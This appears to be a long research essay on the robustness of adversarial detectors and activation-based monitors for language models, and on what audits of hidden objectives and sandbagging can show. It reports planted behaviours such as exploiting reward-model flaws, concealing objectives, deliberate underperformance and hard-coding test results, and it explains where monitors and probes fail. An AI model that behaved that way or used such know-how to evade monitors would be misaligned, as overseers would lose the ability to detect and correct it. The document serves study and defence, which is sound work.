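Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether a claim is plausible, comparing two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have doubted defence A. The theorem shows that defence B could be converted into a slow classifier with the same robustness as defence A, even though the claim for B sounds less remarkable because detection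 seems easier.

Tramèr argued that a slow classifier was unlikely to beat the best fast ones, because nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on attacked images could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so their errors on new images seemed to come from a lack of data. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

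### The test on 14 detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and compared each with the best classifier known at half the distance. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier better than any then known. These are some of the comparisons:

| Images | Change the detector withstands | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
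| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per pixel | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Handwritten digits | Euclidean distance 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better than the best known ones, which is true of most but not all. The gap is 74 percentage points for one detector of altered digits but only 2 for the ImageNet detector in the last row.

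Most of the papers did not report robust risk, so Tramèr added up the error rates they did report. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of normal images, missed up to 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected up to 20% of normal images. Its robust risk was therefore at most 44%, and its robust accuracy at least 56%. This method can count the same image twice, so the papers' results may imply a higher robust accuracy than the table shows.

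The claim about digits at distance 8.9 cannot be true, because that distance is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8. Similarly, no receiver can be sure to detect d errors in a code with minimum distance d.

In most of the 14 papers, the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to get past them. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks. Those results support the test, although a detector that fails it could still be a real breakthrough.

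Certified defences, whose robustness is proved, closely match the factor of two. A certified classifier from 2020 reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector from 2021 reached 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector reached 32% at 16/255.

### Robust accuracy since then

The record of 75.28% at 8/255 comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took the most robust classifier at the time, which had reached 73.71%, and removed small deviations from the average activation in each channel. The same method raised the ImageNet record at 4/255 from 59.56% to 62.12%.

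The leaderboard that Bunzel used doesn't rank CIFAR-10 classifiers at 4/255, but the record classifier's accuracy there must be between 75.28% and 93.6%, its accuracy on unaltered images. Defence B's claim of 90% at 8/255 may therefore be less surprising today than in 2021. A claim of 90% at 16/255 would still imply a classifier almost 15 points above the record.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off at about 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. If so, a claim of much more than 90% for a detector at 16/255 would imply a classifier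 that gives the original label to images that people see differently.

### Monitors that read activations

This theorem applies to an activation monitor as it does to any other detector, even though the monitor has access to more than the input. The network computes the state F(x) from the input x, and the monitor computes its verdict g(F(x)) from that state, so the verdict is a function of the input. Many of the detectors that Tramèr surveyed applied statistical tests to a network's activations. The pattern monitors that either accept a network's label or raise a warning are also detectors in this sense.

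Suppose a monitor reads a language model's state and either labels the prompt as dangerous or harmless, or reports tampering. If it withstands any two replaced tokens, as its developer claims, Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that withstands one. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, the classifier has to search at most about 2.6 million prompts, which is slow but possible. If the monitor withstands four replaced tokens, the classifier withstands two, but the search grows to about 3 trillion prompts.

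For short prompts, an auditor could therefore build the classifier and use it to test the developer's claim. If the monitor labels the original prompt correctly but the classifier mislabels an altered version, the proof shows that the monitor accepted and mislabeled some prompt within the claimed distance. The auditor then has a counterexample to the claim for the original prompt.

Reading activations may still be useful despite the theorem, because a good detector may be much easier to find in a model's states than in the text. But the developer needs to explain why the monitor should do better than the best robust classifiers do at half the distance.

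### Changes that the theorem does not cover

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as an exception. A patch is a small area of an image that an attacker can change completely, and researchers measure it by the number of adjacent pixels. Two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make, so the triangle inequality fails. The number of replaced words obeys the inequality, but a guarantee for two or four words doesn't cover most paraphrases.

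As with certified classifiers, changes within the chosen distance must also preserve the correct label. For example, no detector can be robust to every one-word change to both "How to poison dogs" and "How to feed dogs". To be robust on the first prompt, it would have to reject the second or label it dangerous, but it must also accept the second as harmless.

### Can a fast detector exist without a fast classifier?

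Tramèr's theorem leaves open whether detection is easier than classification for algorithms that must run in a reasonable time. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a very robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn that classifier under a standard cryptographic assumption. Tramèr points out that an efficient algorithm might still learn a detector for this task, because the theorem would convert the detector only into a slow classifier.

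Detection is easier in a related problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies models in which an attacker has hidden a *backdoor*, a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it appears. Some classes of functions allow an efficient defence even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is also faster than learning. But the attacker in this problem tampers with the model, so the result doesn't directly settle Tramèr's question about altered inputs.

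Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, let the defender see the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a model. In theory, a defender that can also reject inputs can withstand changes three times as large as without rejection, though their method may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is plausible by Tramèr's yardstick, because ordinary classifiers had already reached 79% at 4/255.

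Newer studies have also tested whether extra computation improves robustness. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI reasoning models reason for longer, and in many cases the success rate of attacks fell towards zero. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could see that reasoning. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), models that are already robust benefit most from extra computation. So a slow classifier may be more robust than the best fast ones, which weakens Tramèr's plausibility test. But these models reason about a prompt rather than search through its neighbours, so the results don't show how much the constructed classifier would gain.

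For some tasks, detection is harder than giving a good answer. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They proved that detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. They also constructed a task with many acceptable outputs and proved, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attack.

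*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, revised 2026) explains why having a single correct answer matters. One of its defences flags an input when two systems label it differently, since at least one label must be wrong. If a user asks for a poem, two different responses may both be good, so a difference between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. Tramèr's reduction does not apply to the paper's setting because attackers can submit any input, however far from an ordinary one.

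## What counts as distance and as noise inside a network?

In a binary channel, Hamming distance counts the bit errors needed to turn one codeword into another, so codewords at distance 3 are exactly three errors apart. A Euclidean distance of 3 between two network states has no such meaning, because errors in a network don't come in units of length 1. A developer can multiply every distance in a layer by ten without changing what the network does. To tell whether a distance is large, an auditor has to compare it with the size of a particular kind of disturbance.

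### How to multiply a margin by ten

If a developer multiplies all of a layer's states by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10, the next layer computes the same output, but the margin is ten times as large. In the earlier example with four prompts, the margin between the poisoning and feeding prompts rises from 4 to 40, and the tolerance rises from 2 to 20. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the state, so the developer would have to scale everything added to it. The normalisation steps, which rescale the state before each block uses it, would then cancel the change.

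*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates leaves the model's predictions unchanged if later layers undo it. Such a change can alter which states are closest. If we divide only the second number of each state in the example by 10, "How to feed dogs" moves from (0, 4) to (0, 0.4), while "How to poison dogs" stays at (0, 0). These two prompts are 0.4 apart and the two poisoning prompts are still 1 apart, so the closest pair is now the safety-critical one, although the model's predictions are the same. The network remains injective, because an invertible change never merges two states.

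Trained models show a similar effect of scale, so von Strauss also normalised the margins by the average length of a state. A fixed threshold can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some pairs of states were within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none were by the middle layers. This was probably mostly because the states got longer, since the normalised margins hardly changed with depth.

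Longer states help if a computer rounds every number to a multiple of the same fixed step. But the 16-bit format in these experiments rounds each number by at most 1/256 of its value, so a state moves by at most 0.4% of its length, however long it is. The 8-bit and 4-bit tests set the rounding step in proportion to the largest value in the layer, so multiplying the layer by 10 would have made no difference either.

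For these kinds of rounding, the normalised margin is more informative. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, it was about 0.2, again measured at the first percentile instead of the minimum. Half that margin is 10% of the average length of a state, or about 25 times the largest error from rounding a state of that length once to 16 bits.

### Lengths, angles and predictions

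Measuring the angle between two states removes the effect of overall scale. If all states had the same length, a normalised margin of 0.2 would be an angle of about 11.5 degrees. But angles still change when a developer rescales one direction more than another. The states (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and dividing the second coordinate of each by 10 reduces the angle to 5.7 degrees.

A third option is to measure how much a move changes the model's prediction. Researchers usually do this with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small move δ, it is approximately

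½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The matrix J describes how the final state responds to the move, and H describes how the prediction responds to the final state. If a developer makes the layer's states ten times as long, δ becomes ten times as long and J shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the result stays the same. *FishBack* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how much moving a state affects the prediction, and finds that it varies greatly with the direction of the move.

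| Distance | Affected by scaling the whole layer? | Affected by stretching one direction? | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | yes | yes | same state |
| Angle | no | yes | same direction |
| Output-based | no | no | same prediction |

The formula is accurate for small moves. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tested it on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the median ratio of predicted to measured change was 1.000. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) compared distances between related prompts by how well they tracked the change in the model's prediction. An output-based distance did better than Euclidean distance in 94.5% of prompt groups for a Qwen3 model and 99.5% for GPT-2. Adding up the local distances along a straight line between two prompts did better in every group. This success is partly expected, since the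 distance was derived from the same kind of change that the test measured.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that states can be close in Euclidean distance but far apart in output-based distance, or the reverse. For the last layer, *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that the distance between two predictions is at most a constant times the Euclidean distance between the states that produce them. Very different predictions therefore require well-separated final states, although states that are far apart can still give the same prediction.

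That makes output-based distance a poor choice for many monitors. In the experiment with the unfinished sentence about a fox, Llama's final states stayed well apart even though the model predicted the same next word. Similarly, a model may begin its answers to a dangerous and a harmless request with the same word. To tell the requests apart at that point, an auditor needs the differences that output-based distance ignores.

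### Which disturbances add to the state?

Rounding is the easiest disturbance to handle, because the number format limits its size. Random disturbances can come from faulty hardware or deliberately added noise. Their typical length may be known, but their direction varies.

Interpretability tools introduce another kind of error. If an auditor reads a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the state itself, the difference between them acts as noise. This error can be large, and it is not independent random noise, because it depends on the state. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the state could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

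A deliberate change to the prompt passes through the network before it affects the state. In coding terms, the sender has chosen another message, so the half-distance rule doesn't apply. Even a new separator in a translation prompt moved Llama's state much further than the rule allows.

Spreading features out inside a layer does not reliably protect against altered inputs either. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that training on attacked images could improve robustness while increasing the effective number of features in a layer. This happened on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, but the number of features fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The increase does not fit the hypothesis that attackers exploit interference between features in superposition, which predicts that such training should reduce superposition.

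### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose a random disturbance of length r is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along n perpendicular directions, so each squared component is r²/n on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along any fixed direction is therefore r/64.

To make a nearest-state decoder confuse two states at distance m, the disturbance has to move one of them more than m/2 towards the other. A disturbance in exactly that direction needs a length of only m/2. A random one with a typical component of m/2 has a length of 32m. The component is close to normally distributed, which gives these limits:

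| Requirement | Longest disturbance allowed |
|---|---|
| No confusion, whatever the direction | just under 0.5m |
| At most a one-in-a-million chance of confusion with any of 100,000 other states | 4.8m |
| At most a one-in-a-million chance of confusion with one other state | 6.7m |
| At most a 16% chance of confusion with one other state | 32m |

The second row assumes that all 100,000 other states are as close as the margin allows, and adds up their separate risks. The smaller of the two minima reported for Llama's final layer is 0.620. With that margin, the guarantee covers disturbances up to 0.31, but random noise of length 3 would still be very unlikely to confuse any sampled prompt with another.

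The half-distance rule is therefore very conservative for random noise. It also treats all directions alike, although the network is more sensitive to some than to others. In an extreme case, the prediction might depend on only one of the 4,096 directions. By the formula for small moves, a disturbance along that direction would change the prediction 4,096 times as much as a random disturbance of the same length would on average. An attacker who can alter the state would look for such a direction, so tests with random noise provide little evidence about resistance to attack.

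### How far can a state move before the output changes?

When a language model's internal state moves, its output often hardly changes at first and then changes suddenly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. They moved the state after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's state to the other's and ran the remaining layers on the result. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily.

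They conclude that activation space contains *stable regions*, and that similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost no jumps. Gemma was an exception among the models they tested, but later work found the same kind of flat regions in Gemma-2-9B.

Counting neurons doesn't give a better unit of distance. Between two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign, but the output typically jumped only once. A monitor that compares on/off patterns by Hamming distance would count all those changes equally.

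Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large and found that each layer flattened the stable parts further and sharpened the boundary. Holding the attention blocks' outputs fixed changed little, but holding the feed-forward blocks' outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. A disturbance in an early layer therefore passes through more layers that can suppress or amplify it than the same disturbance in a late layer.

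The direction of the disturbance matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states in an early layer towards directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and measured how far they could go before the output changed by a set amount. They compared single directions with mixtures of two. In the simplest case, where both directions are equally sensitive, a mixture in equal parts breaks the plateau when

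2(a/√2)ᵖ = 1,

where a is the size of the push compared with the push needed along one direction alone. With p = 2, a is 1, so the mixture has no disadvantage. A larger p means that the model responds more strongly to the concept directions than to mixtures of them.

The median p was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, and close to 2 for random directions. The mean for concept directions was also above 2 in all six models tested, but the effect is small. At p = 2.30, a mixture has to be pushed only about 5% further. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, so a mixture has to be pushed 12% to 15% further. Imperfect estimates of the features in language models could explain part of the difference.

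Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as evidence that models suppress interference between features, as theories of computation in superposition predict. They also mention other explanations, such as a general robustness to small disturbances that has nothing to do with features.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that states from real text lie in separate regions, or *basins*, and that the model's layers draw nearby states into them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied different basins. Moving the state of a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The later layers then stabilise the wrong response, much as a decoder chooses the wrong codeword when it receives too many errors.

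The distance to a boundary also varies between states. Finlayson and colleagues pushed states from English text towards Chinese, so that the model would continue in Chinese. With a fixed push length, tuned in advance, the model still produced non-Chinese text for 8.2% of tokens from general web pages. Choosing the length for each state so that the state landed in the neighbouring basin reduced this to 6.6%.

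No study here tested safety-critical pairs such as "5 mg" and "50 mg". If both prompts in such a pair lie in the same stable region, the later layers may suppress the difference between them.

### Are sparse autoencoder errors worse than random errors?

Earlier experiments had found that replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than a random disturbance of the same length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that this result depends on how the random directions are chosen. The earlier experiments chose them uniformly, but real states vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real states and used the differences between them as disturbances.

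In the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, these disturbances changed the predictions about as much as reconstruction errors of the same length, though the match was less close in some other layers. So reconstruction errors are not unusually harmful for their length when compared with disturbances that follow the directions in which states normally vary. But an auditor who tests a monitor with uniform random noise would underestimate the effect of reconstruction errors.

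The average error can also be misleading. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that a few tokens have states 10 to 100 times as long as any others. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for nearly all of the squared reconstruction error. A developer could therefore greatly improve the average by reconstructing only those tokens better.

A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise Euclidean error, so an error of a given size counts the same whether or not the model uses the direction it lies in. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that an autoencoder's list of features may hardly change when a number in a clinical text changes, even if the change matters. Three standard training objectives did little to correct this.

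### What is lost without linearity

The minimum distance of a binary linear code equals the smallest weight of any nonzero codeword, but only because the sum of two codewords is another codeword. The sum or difference of two network states is usually not the state of any prompt, so the length of a state doesn't show how close its nearest neighbour is. An auditor has to compare every pair of states to find the minimum distance.

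Linearity also makes every codeword equally well protected. Each codeword of the Hamming code has seven others at distance 3, seven at distance 4 and one at distance 7. Some prompts have much closer neighbours than others, so the margin around one prompt is a poor guide to the margin around another. The effect of an error in a network also depends on the state, whereas flipping a given bit in the Hamming code has the same effect on the checks for every codeword. The same perturbation to a network may have no effect in the middle of a stable region and a large effect near its boundary.

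Researchers also know of no parity checks for a network, that is, equations that the states of real prompts satisfy and all other vectors violate. Checking whether a vector is a sum of a few dictionary directions does not seem to be an adequate substitute. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built states from such sums and found that they lacked the plateaus around real states, even after matching several of their statistical properties.

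Finlayson and colleagues come closer to a working check. Real states usually get longer as they pass through a few layers, while artificial states with the same mean and pattern of variation often get shorter. In the best layer of each of three models, a threshold on this growth separated real from artificial states with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. But the artificial states were drawn at random, not made by slightly altering real ones, so the result doesn't show how well the threshold would detect small alterations. The threshold also cannot detect when a state has been replaced with one from another real prompt, just as a parity check cannot detect a change from one codeword to another.

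Finally, nobody designs the codebook, and two networks can encode the same features in completely different ways. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how similar the networks' states would look on a standard scale where identical representations score 1. If two 4,096-dimensional layers store the same 65,536 features in independent random directions, the formula gives a score of about 0.06. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less.

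Separately trained networks may be more alike than they would be if their directions were random, and von Strauss found that models from the same family had similar normalised margins. But those margins summarise whole layers and don't determine which two prompts are closest, so an auditor has to measure the safety-critical pairs again in each new model.

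## What could an auditor conclude from a separation guarantee?

Suppose an auditor has a list of dangerous requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and measures the distance between the model's states for the two requests in each pair. If every distance is large compared with any disturbance the states are likely to suffer, no such disturbance can make the two requests in a pair indistinguishable. But the auditor wants to know whether a monitor will catch dangerous requests, or whether the model has a hidden objective. When recent audits and monitors failed, it was mostly for reasons that measuring these distances would not have revealed.

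### From states to a conclusion

An auditor who reads activations usually starts by choosing a property, such as whether a request asks for an unsafe dose, and collecting prompts with and without it. They run the model on these prompts and store its activations. Then they train a probe to predict the property, or use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that respond to it, and draw a conclusion about the model from the result.

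In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) carried out all but the last step for 113 properties, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each property, they trained probes on last-token states from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using up to 1,024 examples, and tested the probes on other examples.

Drawing the conclusion is harder, because one good probe result can seem to support several claims that need different evidence:

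| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The states differ | Measured distances |
| A probe can read the difference | Accuracy on prompts the probe has not seen |
| The model uses the difference | A change in the output when someone changes only that part of the state |
| The result covers new kinds of prompts | Tests or a proof that include them |

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar six-level scale. They place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

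### The strongest statement about listed pairs

A margin supports only the claim that the states differ, but it supports that claim very firmly. Suppose the two states in every listed pair are at least 0.8 apart, and rounding and hardware faults together move any state by at most 0.3. Since 0.3 is less than half of 0.8, the auditor can state:

> In this version of the model, at this layer, the states of the two prompts in every listed pair remain at least 0.2 apart when each state is disturbed by up to 0.3. Each disturbed state is also closer to its own original state than to the other prompt's.

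If two states start 0.8 apart and each moves 0.3 towards the other, they end up 0.2 apart. Because the list is finite, the auditor can check the statement exactly.

Even for the listed prompts, this doesn't guarantee a working monitor, because one pair's harmless prompt could have the same state as another pair's dangerous prompt. The auditor also has to measure the margin between all the dangerous prompts and all the harmless ones. If that margin is also at least 0.8, a nearest-state decoder will classify every listed prompt correctly after disturbances of up to 0.3.

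### Why a probe can miss a large difference

A nearest-state decoder needs a stored copy of every listed state. Auditors usually train a linear probe instead, and a linear probe can fail on states that are far apart. Suppose a monitor has to detect dangerous advice, and a two-neuron layer records the verb in one number and whether the sentence is negated in the other:

| Advice | Correct verdict | State |
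|---|---|---|
| Mix these cleaners | dangerous | (1, 1) |
| Don't keep these cleaners apart | dangerous | (−1, −1) |
| Don't mix these cleaners | harmless | (1, −1) |
| Keep these cleaners apart | harmless | (−1, 1) |

The states are the corners of a square, and every dangerous state is a distance of 2 from the nearest harmless one. A nearest-state decoder therefore still distinguishes dangerous states from harmless ones under any disturbance smaller than 1.

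A linear probe computes a score w₁x + w₂y + b and warns if the score is positive. The scores of the two dangerous corners add up to 2b because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores of the two harmless corners. Classifying all four correctly would require 2b to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The probe can therefore classify at most three correctly, even if the corners are moved a hundred times further apart. For example, the score x + y − 1 gets three right but misses "Don't keep these cleaners apart".

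A layer with thousands of dimensions has the opposite problem, because a linear probe can fit a short list too easily. In 4,096 dimensions, any labeling of up to 4,097 states has a linear rule that matches it, as long as the states don't satisfy a special relation like the one between the four corners. An auditor with 2,000 pairs could assign the labels by coin toss and still find a linear rule that matches them all. Perfect accuracy on the listed prompts is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the property, so the auditor also has to test it on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

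### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of how much a restricted decoder can learn from a signal. Its first example is an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains full information about the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it may be useless to anyone else.

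Their definition starts with a set V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f sees x and gives every possible answer a probability. If it gives the correct answer y the probability f[x](y), its penalty is −log₂ f[x](y), so a coin-toss forecast costs 1 bit and a confident correct one costs almost nothing. The lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can achieve is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

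H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without seeing x. The *usable information*, which Xu and colleagues call V-information, is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. When the four corners are equally likely, that is 1 bit, which is enough to determine the verdict. If V contains only linear probes that turn their score into a probability with the logistic curve, the quantity is 0 bits. Such a probe can get three corners right, but any confidence that lowers its total penalty on those three raises its penalty on the fourth by at least as much.

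Suppose the next layer keeps both numbers and adds a third, equal to 0.1 times their product. The third number is 0.1 for dangerous advice and −0.1 for harmless advice, so a linear probe can now classify all four states correctly, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The margin between the two sets grows only from 2 to 2.01, so an auditor who looked only at the margin would hardly notice the change. However, the linear probe tolerates disturbances only up to 0.1, while a nearest-state decoder tolerates disturbances up to about 1.

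In Shannon's theory, processing a signal can never increase the information in it. Processing can increase usable information, which *Data Checklist* (2024) explains by saying that it makes existing information easier to use. Activations can therefore be worth reading even though the model computes them entirely from the text.

An auditor may also want to know what the activations add to the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the definition to measure usable information beyond a baseline. If the average penalty is 0.4 bits for a probe that reads only the text and 0.1 bits for one that also reads the activations, the activations add 0.3 bits of usable information. This comparison matters for results like Schwarz's, where text-only classifiers did nearly as well on matched requests as classifiers that read activations.

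Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if the probe family V is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples. But usable information is an average over the distribution the examples came from, so it can be high even when the activations fail to distinguish one pair of inputs. An auditor therefore needs both the minimum distance, which covers the worst listed pair, and usable information, which measures what a particular kind of probe can read.

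### Does a failed probe mean that information is missing?

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their injectivity theorem that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This follows for exact states, because if every prompt has its own state, the state determines the prompt and all its properties. An auditor whose probes all fail to detect whether a request is harmful therefore cannot conclude that the state lacks the distinction. The probes may be too simple, or their training data may be too limited.

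The claim is too strong for states at limited precision, where some prompts share a state, as in von Strauss's 4-bit tests, and the information that would distinguish them is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues also leave efficient recovery of a prompt from its last state alone to future work.

Where the claim holds, separation alone is almost worthless as evidence about a particular model, because the theorem covers an untrained network with random weights. That network's exact states determine whether a request is harmful, and also whether the request has a prime number of letters. If an auditor reports only that harmful and harmless prompts have different states, that would also be true of the untrained network.

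Nikolaou and colleagues argue from the theorem that anyone who stores hidden states is in effect storing the users' text and should protect it accordingly. This would apply to an auditor who keeps hidden states in their own records.

### Unused differences and unlisted prompts

Even a difference that a probe reads perfectly may not affect what the model does. Suppose two prompts have the states (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), and the later layers use only the first number. A probe that reads the second number can always tell the prompts apart, but the model responds to both the same way. The auditor can discover this by swapping the second numbers and checking whether the output changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which models usually recognised the detail that made a scene dangerous but still judged the scene safe.

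The guarantee also covers only the prompts on the list, and doesn't extend even to reworded versions of them. An attacker will look for a prompt that isn't on the list, so the auditor needs evidence about how probes behave on inputs unlike those used to train them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to behave in some hidden way and asking others to discover the behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these flaws, and it also exploited the other five. They also trained it not to reveal its objective of exploiting such flaws.

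Three teams with access to the model and its training data identified the objective, but a fourth that could only chat with the model did not. The successful teams found the few training documents that described the flaws, in some cases by searching for sparse autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search with text embeddings would also have worked.

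A separation margin would not have indicated whether the model had a hidden objective. The margin measures how far apart one model's states are for two prompts, while a hidden objective is a property of the model that shows up across many prompts. A model with a hidden objective can have states just as well separated as those of a model without one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including models that were not sandbagging. *Sandbagging* means concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged the other three models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5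 expected from coin tosses.

Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms. The first team had trained some models to have odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, and these habits affected the probes. A margin between the states would not have revealed this weakness, because a linear probe measures a single direction, and two states can get the same score while being far apart in other directions. Training each model on one correct answer to a test question was the most effective method. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those from a trial round, are too few to estimate error rates.

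*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. In each attempt, the auditor, an AI agent, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Successful attempts |
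|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Model continues answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read activations. Tools that do read them raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

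The auditing agent sometimes missed a planted behaviour even after a tool had found evidence of it. One such behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's activations discovered it (correlation 0.79). Such an auditor's success therefore depends partly on how openly the model shows the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, so a tool that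 finds them may not find behaviours that develop in ordinary training.

### Probes for deception and harmful requests

A probe can rank examples almost perfectly and still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification, such as inventing a result, on records of a Gemini model at work. The probe's AUC was 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high for long conversations, because if false alarms were independent, about a third of harmless 20-turn conversations would have at least one.

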